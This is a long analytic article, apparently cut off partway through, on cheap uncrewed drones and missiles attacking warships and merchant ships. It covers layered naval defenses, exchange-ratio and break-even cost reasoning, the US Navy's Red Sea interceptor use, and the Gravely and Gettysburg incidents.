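# Drone Attacks on Warships: What They Show About Cheap Autonomy and Naval Defense

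## How uncrewed attackers, ship defenses and exchange costs work

Since 2022, uncrewed boats and aircraft costing tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars apiece have attacked warships worth far more. Ukraine, which has few warships of its own, has sunk several ships of Russia's Black Sea Fleet with uncrewed explosive boats. In the Red Sea, the Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen and gets weapons from Iran, launched drones and missiles at merchant ships and the US destroyers protecting them. The destroyers spent heavily to shoot down or avoid the weapons aimed at them. Attacks have since spread to the Mediterranean and, in 2026, to the waters around the Strait of Hormuz.

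According to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Shipboard Lasers* (2026), some observers think the Navy's surface ships may have to stay out of range of an enemy with many drones and missiles. Others hold that the defenses worked and that the only real complaint is how much they cost. Much of the dispute is about how long a crew has to react and what each shot costs.

### The attackers

A one-way attack drone is a small uncrewed aircraft that flies into its target and explodes. The best known is the Shahed-136, an Iranian propeller-driven design that Russia builds as the Geran-2 and the Houthis call the Waid-2. A drone boat, or uncrewed surface vessel, is a crewless speedboat with an explosive charge in its hull. An underwater drone carries its explosive to the target below the surface, like a slow torpedo with a very long range.

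The Shahed figures below come from *Shahed-131 and 136*, an entry in the missile database of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The rest comes from three pages on Covert Shores, a naval analysis site: *Overview Of Ukrainian Maritime Drones (USVs) Of The Russo-Ukrainian War*, *Houthi’s Blowfish*, and *Ukraine Maritime Drones*, which gives the price of an early Ukrainian boat.

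| Attacker | Top speed | Range | Explosive or payload | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shahed-136 (one-way attack drone) | 180 km/h | 1,000–2,500 km | 20–50 kg | $20,000–50,000 |
| Magura V5 (Ukrainian drone boat) | 78 km/h | about 830 km | 320 kg | about $250,000 for an early type |
| Sea Baby (Ukrainian drone boat) | 91 km/h | 1,000 km with extra fuel | 850 kg | — |
| Toofan-2 (Houthi drone boat) | 76 km/h | — | 400 kg | — |
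| Marichka (Ukrainian underwater drone) | — | 1,000 km | — | about $433,000 |

The boats are slower than the aircraft but carry at least six times as much explosive. They hit at the waterline, where a hole lets in water, and an operator can aim for the engine room. One hit does not always sink a warship, however. In January 2017 the Houthis sent three explosive boats at the Saudi frigate *Al Madinah*. The attack killed two of the crew and seriously damaged the ship, but it survived. A Shahed's charge explodes on the superstructure, so it is better suited to wrecking a radar or starting a fire than to sinking a destroyer.

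Cheap drones have serious difficulty hitting ships because ships move. The early Shahed follows a preprogrammed route to fixed coordinates. It needs more than an hour to fly 200 kilometers, and in that time a destroyer making 30 knots can travel 60 kilometers. To hit a ship under way, the drone needs late corrections from an operator or its own software. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Era of Drone Warfare Takes Root in Iran* states that the Shahed's guidance will hit whatever it is aimed at unless someone shoots it down, which may be fair for an attack on a refinery but not for one on a moving ship.

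CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* describes how Russia has been adding cameras and radio modems to its drones so that an operator can watch live video and redirect them in flight. It also describes jet-powered versions that reach about 500 kilometers per hour. Russia has made these changes for use against Ukraine on land. Ukraine's drone boats have been remotely controlled over satellite links from the beginning, and the Sea Baby also has AI aids for when jamming cuts the link, according to Military Times' *Ukraine is launching strike drones from everything including Black Sea robo boats* (2026). The Houthis lack such links, so a human pilot takes the boat to the start of its attack run and then climbs onto another vessel.

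Underwater drones are the least documented type. They are harder to see and to stop with gunfire than boats, but they are slower, and a small one such as Ukraine's Toloka must keep a mast above the surface to communicate.

All of these differ from the weapons that navies spent decades preparing for. An anti-ship cruise missile is in effect a small uncrewed jet. It typically flies a few meters above the waves at just under the speed of sound and finds the ship with its own radar. An anti-ship ballistic missile is a rocket that arcs high and comes down at several times the speed of sound. The United States Institute of Peace's *Houthi Explainer* lists the Houthis' Asif, a missile of this type, with a range of up to 400 kilometers and a 500-kilogram warhead. Both kinds of missile leave the defender far less time to react than a Shahed does and hit at least ten times as hard.

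The drone's advantage is that an attacker can buy so many. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia’s Drone Strikes* puts a Shahed drone at $35,000 and finds that fewer than one in ten hits its target in Ukraine. Each hit therefore costs more than $350,000, but Russia can still afford mass salvos almost daily.

### The defenses, in the order an attacker meets them

A ship's defense begins before the enemy launches a weapon. The Congressional Research Service describes a long-standing US approach of breaking the "kill chain", the sequence of steps an enemy must complete to hit a ship. The Navy can hide the ship, jam the sensors used to find it, or bomb the launchers.

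Aircraft get the first chance to stop a weapon after it is launched. Fighters from a carrier can shoot down drones far from the fleet, and helicopters can hunt uncrewed boats. Russia has had some success with helicopters against Ukrainian boats, as Naval Technology reports, and the boats remain most vulnerable to attack from the air.

The next defense is long-range missiles, which on US ships are the SM-2 and SM-6 of the Standard Missile family. An SM-2 costs roughly $2.2 million and an SM-6 roughly $4.3 million, according to *The Hidden Cost of a Missile* (Schuh, 2025). Their range lets one destroyer protect other ships over a wide area. The Evolved Sea Sparrow Missile has a shorter range and mostly protects the ship that fires it. At closer range still, the crew can use the five-inch main gun.

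The last gun is the Phalanx Close-In Weapon System, a radar-controlled 20-millimeter Gatling gun. The ammunition is cheap, but the gun leaves very little margin for error. When the destroyer USS *Gravely* used its Phalanx on a Houthi cruise missile, the missile had come within a mile of the ship. CSIS's *Cost and Value in Air and Missile Defense Intercepts* treats the risk of letting a missile get that close as a drawback of the cheaper shot.

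A crew can use jamming and decoys at any point in an engagement where the attacker depends on a radio link, satellite navigation or a radar seeker. These defenses can be very effective over land. A Ukrainian Air Force official cited by CSIS claimed that electronic warfare neutralizes nearly half the Gerans in some night attacks.

An attacker that gets past all of these defenses and reaches the ship is called a leaker. Layered defenses are attractive because their effects multiply. If four layers each stopped 70% of the attackers that reached them, only about 1 attacker in 120 would leak. But this calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, and they don't. In Modern War Institute's *The Indispensable Interceptor*, Peter Mitchell, a US Army air defense officer, stresses that the cheaper layers rely on the expensive ones for detection and tracking. If the main radar misses a drone,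 several layers may miss it too.

Some attackers face only some of these layers. Drone boats travel on the surface, while a ship's missiles are designed mainly for aircraft, so the ship relies mostly on helicopters, guns and jamming to stop them. Most of these layers are useless against underwater drones.

### Horizon, saturation and magazine depth

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines while the sea curves away beneath them, so a ship's radar cannot detect a low attacker until it comes over the radar horizon. A standard approximation for the distance to this horizon, in kilometers, is 4.1 × (√*h* + √*t*), where *h* is the radar's height and *t* the target's, both in meters.

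For a radar assumed to be 16 meters above the water, a drone boat half a meter high comes over the horizon at about 19 kilometers and, at 78 kilometers per hour, takes 15 minutes to arrive. A Shahed flying at 100 meters appears at 57 kilometers and takes 19 minutes. A cruise missile flying 5 meters above the sea appears at 26 kilometers, but at 1,000 kilometers per hour it arrives in about a minute and a half.

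These are the longest warning times that the horizon allows a ship's own radar. A small hull is easy to lose among waves, and a crew that first notices the boat at 2 kilometers has about a minute and a half to respond, the same as with the missile. An aircraft with a radar, flying at 3,000 meters, has a radar horizon of more than 200 kilometers, which is one reason ships without air cover are so much worse off.

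Saturation means sending more attackers at once than the defender can engage in the time available. Suppose a close-in gun can reach approaching drones for 30 seconds and needs 10 seconds for each, including the time to swing to the next. It stops three, and a fourth arriving with them gets past the gun even if it has ammunition left.

Magazine depth, the number of shots a ship carries before it must reload, is a separate limit. US destroyers have 90 or 96 missile cells and cruisers have 122, according to the Congressional Research Service, but some cells hold land-attack missiles or anti-submarine rockets, which leaves perhaps a few dozen interceptors. Crews may sometimes fire two at one target to be sure of hitting it. They cannot refill the cells under way, so the ship has to go to a port or a calm anchorage, possibly hundreds of miles away, and then return. With 40 interceptors and two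 shots per target (again, assumed numbers), a destroyer can engage 20 attackers with missiles. Twenty drones at $30,000 each cost $600,000, and they can arrive over a month rather than all at once.

The salvo equation describes how the number of attackers, the number of interceptors and the hit rates combine. To understand the cases, it is enough to distinguish between how quickly a ship can engage attackers and how many interceptors it carries. Faster-firing weapons help with the first limit, and reloading at sea would help with the second.

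### The exchange ratio and the break-even rule

The exchange ratio is what the defender spends to stop one attacker, divided by what that attacker cost:

*exchange ratio = (shots fired per attacker stopped × price per shot) ÷ price of the attacker*

In a hypothetical case, a destroyer fires two $2 million missiles at a $30,000 drone and destroys it. The cost ratio is $4 million to $30,000, or about 133 to 1. "Shots per attacker stopped" has to include misses and second shots taken for safety. Newspaper comparisons of one missile with one drone leave these out.

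The ratio depends heavily on the price of the drone, which nobody outside the factories knows well. Phenomenal World (2026), an online magazine, quotes a CSIS survey of estimates for the Shahed. An Israeli missile expert guessed as little as $20,000, while a British analyst who inspected parts of a captured one said about $80,000. At those prices, the ratio for the same two missiles is 200 to 1 or 50 to 1. Some news reports have put the price of a Houthi drone at $2,000, which would make the ratio 2,000 to 1.

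Even a correct ratio cannot settle whether to fire. For that the crew needs a break-even rule:

*firing pays when: cost of the shots < added chance of a hit × loss from a hit*

The relevant figure is the added risk from holding back missiles, not the total risk of a hit, because the crew still has guns and jamming. Suppose holding back missiles adds a 10% chance of a hit that would do $100 million in damage. The expected loss is $10 million, which exceeds the $4 million spent on firing, so firing is justified even at a cost ratio of 133 to 1. It remains justified as long as the added chance is above 4%. If the hit would destroy the ship, that threshold drops to 0.16%, using Schuh's value of $2.5 billion for a destroyer. Counting the value of the sailors' lives would lower it further.

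CSIS, Modern War Institute and Schuh all make some version of this argument against judging air defense by exchange ratios, but it can be taken too far. In *Calculating The True Value of Air Defence*, Shiffer (2024), a US Navy commander, compares the $17 million that US and British forces spent in one day on stopping 24 Houthi missiles and drones with the $120 million value of a tanker and its cargo. He gives the ratio as 1 to 9.4, though his figures work out at about 1 to 7. The comparison assumes that the tanker would certainly have been lost if nobody had fired, but the tanker in question, the *Marlin Luanda*, was hit and stayed afloat. The break-even rule supports a more modest and more reliable conclusion, that the $17 million was well spent if it reduced the chance of losing one such ship and its cargo by at least 14 percentage points, which is easy to believe with 24 weapons in the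 air.

The rule counts a missile at its purchase price, but a missile that the ship cannot replace for weeks may be worth much more. Suppose firing the last two adds 5 percentage points to the chance that a ballistic missile will get through later and do $500 million in damage. That adds $25 million to the expected cost of the shots, so the crew should now leave the drone to the guns.

The exchange ratio matters more when munitions are scarce. The Congressional Research Service considers a bad ratio acceptable against an enemy with few weapons, because firing saves lives and ships. Against China, which could keep building drones and missiles in great numbers, the same ratio could become unaffordable, and the navy could run out of munitions even if captains were right to fire each time.

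### How far to trust the public evidence

Many of the figures for these attacks come from one of the two sides. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) puts the effectiveness of Ukraine's sea drones at "nearly 90%" and Russia's losses at 20 times what Ukraine spent on the drones. It doesn't give the number of boats launched or define effectiveness. The percentage might be the share of boats that hit something or the share of missions in which at least one did, and these could be very different.

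Video is better evidence, but the attacker selects it. Operators steer the boats by camera, so Ukraine holds the footage of its own attacks and decides what to release. It has little reason to publish footage of a boat that breaks down halfway or loses its link. Five filmed hits could come from ten launches or a hundred. It is also hard to tell how many boats the defenders stopped. Covert Shores notes that when boats failed to hit the Russian intelligence ships *Ivan Khurs* and *Priazovye* in 2023, some may have been immobile before Russian gunners engaged them.

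Satellite images are independent of both sides and are strong evidence when a ship is missing, but damage is harder to judge from them. In December 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, said that an underwater drone had crippled a submarine in the port of Novorossiysk, while Russia's Black Sea Fleet said the attack had damaged no ship or submarine, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *First ever underwater drone strike on Russian submarine carried out by Ukraine* (2025). Images showed a broken pier. The War Zone's *Aftermath Of Ukraine's Underwater Drone Attack On Russian Submarine* reports that the blast was apparently less than 65 feet from the submarine's stern, but found no clear sign of emergency work to keep it afloat. The Maritime Executive's *Satellite Imaging Shows Ukrainian Drone Hit Pier, Not Russian Sub* (2025) describes the images as favoring the Russian account without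 proving it. The explosion shows that the attack got into a defended harbor, but whether it put the submarine out of action is still unclear.

The American record is fuller, but it lacks a reliable figure for shots per attacker stopped, which the exchange ratio requires. US officials have given counts of targets shot down in the Red Sea and of missiles fired there. The Congressional Research Service cautions that some kills may have taken more than one missile, and that ships may have fired others at targets they failed to hit. Dividing missiles fired by targets shot down therefore gives only a rough estimate, and it lumps $30,000 drones together with ballistic missiles.

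## US warships under Houthi fire in the Red Sea, October 2023 to January 2025

On October 19, 2023, twelve days after Hamas attacked Israel, the destroyer USS *Carney* spent ten hours in the Red Sea shooting down 15 Houthi drones and four Houthi cruise missiles. The Navy called it the most intense combat for one of its warships since World War II, according to Task & Purpose's *In 15 months, the Navy fired more air defense missiles*. The ship fought 51 engagements before it went home.

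In December 2023 the United States announced Operation Prosperity Guardian, a multinational effort to protect merchant ships from the Houthis, and in January 2024 US and British forces began striking Houthi targets in Yemen. The destroyers mostly fought small engagements. Navy Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) found that official statements up to then usually described ships shooting down one or two targets at a time.

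In one of the more complex attacks, in November 2024, the Houthis sent drones, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles at the destroyers *Stockdale* and *Spruance*, but did no damage. By late December they had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times, according to a Navy investigation chart described in Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). They announced a partial halt to their attacks in January 2025, after Israel and Hamas agreed to a ceasefire.

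The Navy lost no ships in those 15 months. Bryan Clark, a retired Navy commander at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Task & Purpose that this was "kind of amazing" but the cost had been "pretty enormous". Jan van Tol, a retired warship captain, cautioned early in the campaign that the Houthi weapons did not seem to be very high-performance. The campaign is good evidence that destroyers can stop this mix of weapons in these numbers, but much weaker evidence that they could stop bigger salvos or better missiles.

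### What the ships fired and what it cost

The Navy said little about how many missiles it was using until January 2025, when Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, the head of its surface forces, gave the totals at a conference. *Navy Just Revealed Tally Of Surface-To-Air Missiles Fired* (Ziezulewicz, 2025) reports that ships had fired 120 SM-2s, 80 SM-6s, 160 five-inch shells, and 20 Evolved Sea Sparrows and SM-3s combined. The SM-3 intercepts ballistic missiles above the atmosphere. Ships, aircraft and submarines together had engaged more than 400 Houthi drones, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles. McLane said the Navy was using "about two rounds per incoming missile", which he considered normal by historical standards.

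The figure of 380 engagements in some reports of the conference is almost certainly the number of rounds fired. *Navy's Fight in Red Sea Used 220 Missiles*, a Military.com article, states that the ships fired 220 missiles and 160 shells in 380 separate engagements, but 220 plus 160 is 380. If there had been 380 engagements, the ships would have fired an average of one round in each, which would contradict McLane's figure of two.

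McLane did not put a price on the tally, but TWZ's *What The Navy's Ship-Launched Missiles Actually Cost* gives unit prices from five years of Pentagon budget documents. (TWZ is the current name of The War Zone.) With those prices, the sum looks like this:

| Weapon | Fired | Price each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SM-2 | 120 | $2.53 million | $303.6 million |
| SM-6 | 80 | $4.27 million | $341.6 million |
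| Sea Sparrow and SM-3 combined | 20 | $1.49–12.51 million | $29.8–250.2 million |
| All missiles | 220 | — | $675–895 million |

The low total assumes that all 20 missiles in the third row were Sea Sparrows, and the high total assumes that all 20 were Block IBs, the cheaper version of the SM-3. The 160 five-inch shells would add only $1.6 million, even at an assumed $10,000 each.

Most of those 20 missiles may have been fired to defend Israel from Iran rather than to fight the Houthis. In April 2024 two destroyers in the eastern Mediterranean fired four to seven SM-3s at Iranian ballistic missiles heading for Israel, according to USNI News' *SM-3 Ballistic Missile Interceptor Used for First Time in Combat, Officials Confirm*. In October two others fired 12 interceptors for the same purpose, and most were probably SM-3s, according to CSIS's *Did the U.S. Defense of Israel from Missile Attacks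 Meaningfully Deplete Its*. Ziezulewicz thinks the tally probably includes the April missiles. If it includes the October ones too, as many as 19 of the 20 were used to defend Israel, and the missiles that ships fired against the Houthis cost about $650 million.

Replacing the missiles would cost more. The $2.53 million listed for an SM-2 pays for a kit that upgrades an older SM-2 to the current version, and the Navy cannot upgrade a missile it has already fired. CSIS suggests buying SM-6s instead. At $4.27 million each, 200 of them would cost $854 million.

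Even that price may be too low. The Department of Defense's *FY 2025 Program Acquisition Costs by Weapon System* lists 125 SM-6s for $489 million in fiscal year 2023 and 125 for $755 million in 2025, or $3.9 million and $6 million per missile. The 2024 purchase works out to $9.7 million per missile in the department's *FY 2026 President's Budget Exhibit P-1* (2025). CSIS attributes the 2024 jump to a new version with a different rocket motor. Dividing a budget line by a quantity gives only a rough price, which varies widely by year.

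A figure of $1 billion also circulates, but it covers the eastern Mediterranean as well as the Red Sea. *Nearly $1B In Munitions Fired In Red Sea, Mediterranean* (Everstine) attributes it to the Navy Secretary, who gave it in April 2024, nine months before the tally, as a total for munitions that included the defense of Israel. A month later, a Navy admiral said only "a billion dollars in munitions since last October" (Fabey, *US Navy seeks to replenish, bolster surface forces*), which is probably why people took the figure for the cost of shooting down Houthi drones.

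Much of what the Navy fired was designed to attack targets on land or at sea, not for air defense. *770 Weapons Expended By Eisenhower Carrier Strike Group* (Trevithick, 2024) lists what the carrier *Dwight D. Eisenhower*, its escorts and their aircraft used in one nine-month deployment. The ships fired 155 Standard Missiles and 135 Tomahawk land-attack cruise missiles. Aircraft launched 60 air-to-air missiles and 420 air-to-surface weapons. The Tomahawks alone cost about $255 million.

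These numbers also show why it matters how many missiles a ship can carry. The carrier's regular escorts were a cruiser and two destroyers, with a little over 300 missile cells between them. The 155 Standard Missiles and 135 Tomahawks fired add up to 290, and some cells would have held other weapons. Trevithick could not establish whether the count includes missiles fired by two more destroyers that joined the group for part of the time. If it does not, the regular escorts must have come close to emptying their cells or gone into port to reload.

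### Why the tally gives no cost per drone

The ships engaged only some of the 400 Houthi weapons, so their cost per weapon was not simply $650 million divided by 400, or $1.6 million. Aircraft shot at many of them, with missiles that the $650 million does not include. Submarines cannot shoot down drones, so their share of the 400 was presumably weapons they hit on the ground.

If the ships fired two SM-2s or SM-6s at each target, in line with McLane's figure of two rounds per incoming missile, then 200 missiles went to about 100 targets, at roughly $6.5 million per target. That is four times the other figure, and neither figure is specific to drones.

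The destroyer *Spruance* shows the difficulty on a smaller scale. On one deployment it shot down three ballistic missiles, three cruise missiles and seven drones. If the crew fired two SM-6s at each ballistic missile and two SM-2s at each cruise missile, those interceptors would have cost about $41 million. Stopping the drones would have cost another $35 million, or $5.1 million apiece, with two SM-2s for each drone, but almost nothing with the five-inch gun. McLane said that crews were using guns, jamming and aircraft against "more modest threats" such as drones, but he did not say how often.

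The price of the drones is just as uncertain. Estimates range from $2,000 in some news reports, which may describe something much smaller than a Shahed, to a British analyst's estimate of $80,000 for a captured Shahed. CSIS notes some evidence that people underestimate what Houthi weapons cost. Neither figure is necessarily what the Houthis pay, since Iran may charge them little or nothing. Two SM-2s cost $5.06 million, so firing two at one drone could cost anywhere from 63 to about 2,500 times the price of the drone.

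Every one of those ratios is bad for the defender. What the public figures cannot settle is how often the Navy paid it.

### The dispute over the exchange ratio

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, called using expensive missiles on cheap drones "just a terrible equation for us". He thought the equation was more realistic when the targets were the Houthis' more advanced missiles. McLane told the conference that captains were not worrying about what a missile costs, "nor should they be".

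For many critics, the stockpile is a bigger problem than the money. Clark told Task & Purpose that by most estimates the Navy would run out of weapons within a few days of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. At his February 2025 confirmation hearing to be Navy Secretary, John Phelan said the stockpile was at a "dangerously low level". Neither statement included inventory numbers, which are classified. Missiles fired at drones in the Red Sea left fewer for a war with China, but the Red Sea was only one of several drains on US munitions.

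Wes Rumbaugh argues in CSIS's analysis of intercept costs that the exchange ratio is a poor guide to what a ship should do. An interceptor has to catch a fast and sometimes maneuvering target, so it needs more speed and better guidance than most of the weapons it stops. A high price is therefore not in itself evidence of a mistake, and defensive missiles in the 2024 US budget cost roughly twice as much as offensive ones on average.

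Rumbaugh's main operational argument is that the destroyers were protecting merchant ships scattered over a stretch of sea too wide for short-range weapons to cover, whereas an SM-2 can reach about 90 nautical miles. This argument is strong when the merchant ships are far away, but weaker when they are sailing in convoy. The destroyer *O'Kane*, for example, successfully used its five-inch gun against drones while escorting merchant ships.

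He also points out that a captain can only fire what the ship loaded in port. Because the Houthis had ballistic and cruise missiles, the ship had to carry interceptors that could stop them. Running short of these when a ballistic missile arrived could be catastrophic. If only drones came, the crew might have to use the same interceptors on them. This is a good defense of the captain, but it only partly answers the critics, because the Navy decides what to buy and load. For example, four Sea Sparrows fit in one missile cell, so a ship can carry many more of them if it gives up some range.

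Finally, Rumbaugh compares the interceptors with what they protected. About 10% of the world's seaborne trade passed through the Red Sea in 2023, and a destroyer costs roughly $2 billion. The argument is stronger for the destroyer than for the trade. Much of the merchant traffic left the Red Sea despite the Navy's efforts, so the missiles can't be credited with saving all of that trade.

Rumbaugh writes that the United States "cannot afford to play catch against every Houthi missile attack", and sees air defense as a way to gain time for some other solution. A heavier US bombing campaign followed in 2025. Later in 2024 he called the Navy's rate of SM-2 use in the Red Sea a reasonable concern. There is therefore less disagreement than there first seems to be, because firing an SM-2 at a drone can be the right decision for the captain even if having to do so repeatedly shows that the navy has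 bought the wrong mix of weapons.

The Navy changed what it fired at drones. By mid-2024, aircraft were using Sidewinder missiles, which cost about $500,000 each, and Hellfires, which cost about $150,000. Slower use of Standard Missiles suggests the change was substantial. Ships had reportedly fired around 100 by February 2024, after less than four months, and took about eleven more months to fire the next 100. Some of the slowdown may reflect changes in the pace or type of Houthi attacks.

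### *Gravely* and the cheaper shot

On the night of January 30, 2024, the Houthis fired an anti-ship cruise missile toward the Red Sea, and the destroyer USS *Gravely* shot it down without injuries or damage. CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East, disclosed little more than this in its statement *Houthis fire anti-ship cruise missile toward Red Sea* (2024). The statement omits that the missile came within a nautical mile of the ship and that the crew stopped it with the Phalanx gun.

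US destroyers had previously intercepted such missiles at eight miles or more, according to a CNN report quoted in TWZ's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*. A missile flying at 1,000 kilometers per hour covers eight miles in about 45 seconds and one nautical mile in less than seven seconds. If the gun had missed or jammed, the crew would have had no time to try anything else.

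Rumbaugh uses the incident to test the advice to use cheaper weapons. The gun's ammunition probably cost less than the missile it destroyed, so by the exchange ratio this was one of the best engagements of the campaign. It was also perhaps the closest the Houthis came to hitting a US warship. The ratio clearly omits an important factor, the danger to the ship, because it ranks this engagement above a safe intercept at eight miles.

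Nobody has shown that *Gravely*'s crew chose the gun to save money, and it is very unlikely that they did. A defense official declined to tell Navy Times why they had used it. Van Tol suggested that the incoming missile may have been flying so low that the crew detected it late. The crew may also have tried a Sea Sparrow or the five-inch gun first and missed. The incident therefore shows how little margin the last layer of defense leaves, but it is not evidence of what happens when a captain deliberately saves an interceptor.

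It also involved a cruise missile, whereas the complaint about cost is mainly about drones. A Shahed takes about 37 seconds to cover the last nautical mile, more than five times as long as the cruise missile, and carries a much smaller explosive charge. A crew might reasonably let a drone come closer than they would a cruise missile, provided they are sure which it is.

Warships sometimes have to use guns. Clark says small drones often get too close for missiles, which have a minimum range, to engage them in time. At that distance, guns are more effective as well as cheaper.

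### Replacing the missiles

Production capacity, as well as funding, limits how quickly the Navy can replace the missiles its ships fired. The Pentagon planned to buy 125 SM-6s in fiscal year 2025, which it described as the factory's maximum production rate. At that rate, replacing the 80 SM-6s fired in the Red Sea would take nearly eight months. If the Navy also used SM-6s to replace the 120 SM-2s it fired, it would need more than a year and a half of production. The 2025 budget ultimately paid for only 78 Standard Missiles, fewer than the number of SM-6s fired.

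Missiles also take years to arrive after the Pentagon pays for them. CSIS calculated that the size of the 2025 SM-3 order would not affect deliveries until 2028, and Small Wars Journal's *The U.S. Munitions Problem* (2026) gives a delivery time of about five and a half years. But missiles ordered years ago keep arriving, which is why CSIS thought in 2024 that the alarm over a dozen SM-3s fired to defend Israel was overblown. Those missiles were about 2.5% of all SM-3s delivered up to then.

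Sullivan blamed the slow pace on the missiles' complexity, since many of their parts also have long lead times. The number of US contractors making tactical missiles also fell, from 13 in 1990 to three in 2020, according to a Brookings Institution count in the Military.com article.

Irregular orders also raise interceptor prices. CSIS's *The Depleting Missile Defense Interceptor Inventory* puts the price of a Block IB SM-3 at around $9 million in the 2021 purchase and nearly $24 million in a supplemental purchase for 2024. Rumbaugh thinks uncertainty over whether production would continue drove up the price, and calls it an extreme example. If the Navy buys interceptors only after using them, it can pay far more than the listed price.

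The Navy was still asking for replacements in 2025. The U.S. Navy's *Navy FY26 UPL* (2025), a list of requests left out of the regular budget, includes $841 million to increase munitions production and replace weapons used in recent conflicts. Most of that, $694 million, was for air-to-air missiles, and only $62 million was for SM-6s, enough for about 14. Using aircraft instead of ships to intercept attacks saves the ships' missiles but uses up the aircraft's. The war with Iran that began in 2026 put a new and much larger demand on the Navy's stocks.

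### *Gettysburg* and the strain on crews

Early on December 22, 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired two SM-2 missiles at American jets coming in to land on the carrier *Harry S. Truman*, destroying one and narrowly missing the other. The Navy's investigation found a long chain of failures, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* and Air Force Times.

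*Gettysburg* was responsible for the carrier group's air defense, but it had rejoined the group only three days earlier. It had operated with the group for seven of the previous 45 days. One official complained that the ships had never had time in training to find out what did not work and try something else.

That evening the group carried out its first strikes on Yemen. Link 16, the data network through which US ships and aircraft share their positions, went down for about three hours. The Houthis responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crew of *Gettysburg* expected. Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the group. *Gettysburg* also had to reduce its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and the radar plane overhead was having problems too.

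The sailors on watch believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and they did not know that the ship's system for identifying friendly aircraft was not working properly. When two Super Hornets approached the carrier, the crew mistook them for Houthi cruise missiles.

The two men in the first jet saw the missile turn toward them and ejected before it hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet and fell into the sea. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, but almost five minutes passed before the carrier group's battle watch captain ordered a cease-fire. The crew of *Gettysburg* had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

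The investigation concluded that the captain's decision to fire was "neither responsible nor prudent", and the Navy removed him from command. It also found that people at several levels could have prevented the accident. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the group.

Poor training and broken equipment can cause friendly fire in any war, so cheap drones alone don't explain this. But when drones and cruise missiles attack frequently, a crew has to keep deciding very quickly what each radar contact is, and after weeks of real attacks a hostile missile seems a likely explanation. Waiting for a better look is fairly safe if the contact is a drone, but may be fatal if it is a cruise missile.

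The break-even rule also leaves out this cost. If 1 in 50 shots at unidentified targets destroyed a friendly jet worth $70 million, the expected cost of each such shot would rise by $1.4 million, not counting the lives of the crew. The real risk in the Red Sea was probably much lower, but it was not zero. The 120 SM-2s in the tally also include the two missiles that *Gettysburg* fired at its own side, unless the Navy left them out.

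The identification fault turned out to affect ships across the fleet. By December 2025 the Navy had spent more than $55 million fixing this and other problems in Aegis, the combat system on its cruisers and destroyers.

### From 40 days to 48 hours

The Navy became much faster at learning from its engagements. After the first Red Sea engagement, analysts took about 40 days to work through the ship's data, McLane said. By January 2025 they took 48 hours, plus a few more for final checks.

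Admiral James Kilby, then the Navy's second-ranking officer, recalled that when he was a young officer, his ship mailed tapes from its combat system for analysis and waited months for the results. By then the crew generally could not remember what they had done. Now a ship sends terabytes of data from an engagement to Navy agencies and companies, which process it and report back to the captain and the rest of the surface fleet. Most of the improvement seems to come from getting the data off the ship quickly and having the specialists work on it together.

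The analysts reconstruct what happened from the recordings because, as McLane put it, "human memory is fallible". If they find a software problem, specialists fly out to make sure the ship has the right version installed correctly. If the problem is with procedure, they can tell the crew which buttons to press next time. The lessons also go into a "Red Sea Syllabus" for ships preparing to deploy.

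The Houthis attempted more than 200 attacks on Navy forces in about 14 months, or roughly one every two days. At the old speed, they would have made about 20 more attempts before the fleet had the full analysis of any one attack, while at the new speed the fleet could have the results before the next attack or soon after.

Even so, 14 months into the campaign, *Gettysburg* went into action with an identification system that had been failing for weeks. The crew had not properly reported the failures up the chain of command, and the Navy learned how widespread the fault was only after the shootdown.

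## Houthi attacks on merchant ships, 2023 to 2026

While US destroyers were shooting down Houthi weapons, the Houthis were attacking cargo ships and tankers, which have no interceptors and at most a few armed guards. In the two years from November 2023, they attacked 178 vessels, sank four and killed nine sailors. None of their 200-odd attacks on US Navy forces up to December 2024 hit a ship.

### How many ships the Houthis hit, and with what

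Attack totals differ because people count different things. Yeni Yemen's *ACLED Report* cites figures from ACLED, which records conflicts worldwide, of more than 520 Houthi attacks and at least 176 commercial vessels targeted by mid-2025. The Wilson Center's *Timeline* cites a Pentagon count of more than 190 attacks on naval and commercial ships in the first eight months.

Hits are harder to count. In early 2024, the naval magazine marineforum put the total at 32 damaged merchant ships, one of which sank. Excluding weapons that US forces destroyed on the ground, its estimates imply that the Houthis launched about 181 aerial drones, 93 missiles, three drone boats and one underwater drone. That is roughly one damaged merchant ship for every nine weapons launched, even though the Houthis aimed some of them at warships and navies shot many down.

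RUSI's *Securing the Red Sea*, an early 2024 analysis from a British defense think tank, explains why merchant ships were much easier to hit than warships. The Houthis' main weakness was finding targets, but they could estimate a ship's position from its public tracking signal or from an Iranian surveillance ship, fire a cruise missile in that direction, and let its seeker find a target. A warship can maneuver and use decoys against such a missile, but a merchant ship can do very little.

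RUSI doubted that Houthi ballistic missiles could steer well enough to hit moving ships. The missiles seem to have improved later. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point describes hits and near misses at 300 to 600 kilometers, including strikes on the *Groton* in August 2024, as "significant feats of marksmanship".

### The *Tutor*, the *Magic Seas* and the *Eternity C*

Most merchant ships hit by missiles or aerial drones survived. Drone boats attacked three of the four ships that sank. The fourth, the *Rubymar*, sank about two weeks after a missile hit it in February 2024.

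The Houthis first used an explosive drone boat in this campaign on January 4, 2024, but it hit nothing. Marine Corps Times' *Houthis have attacked ships in the Red Sea 25 times since November* notes that such a boat can wait at sea for hours while its operators look for a target.

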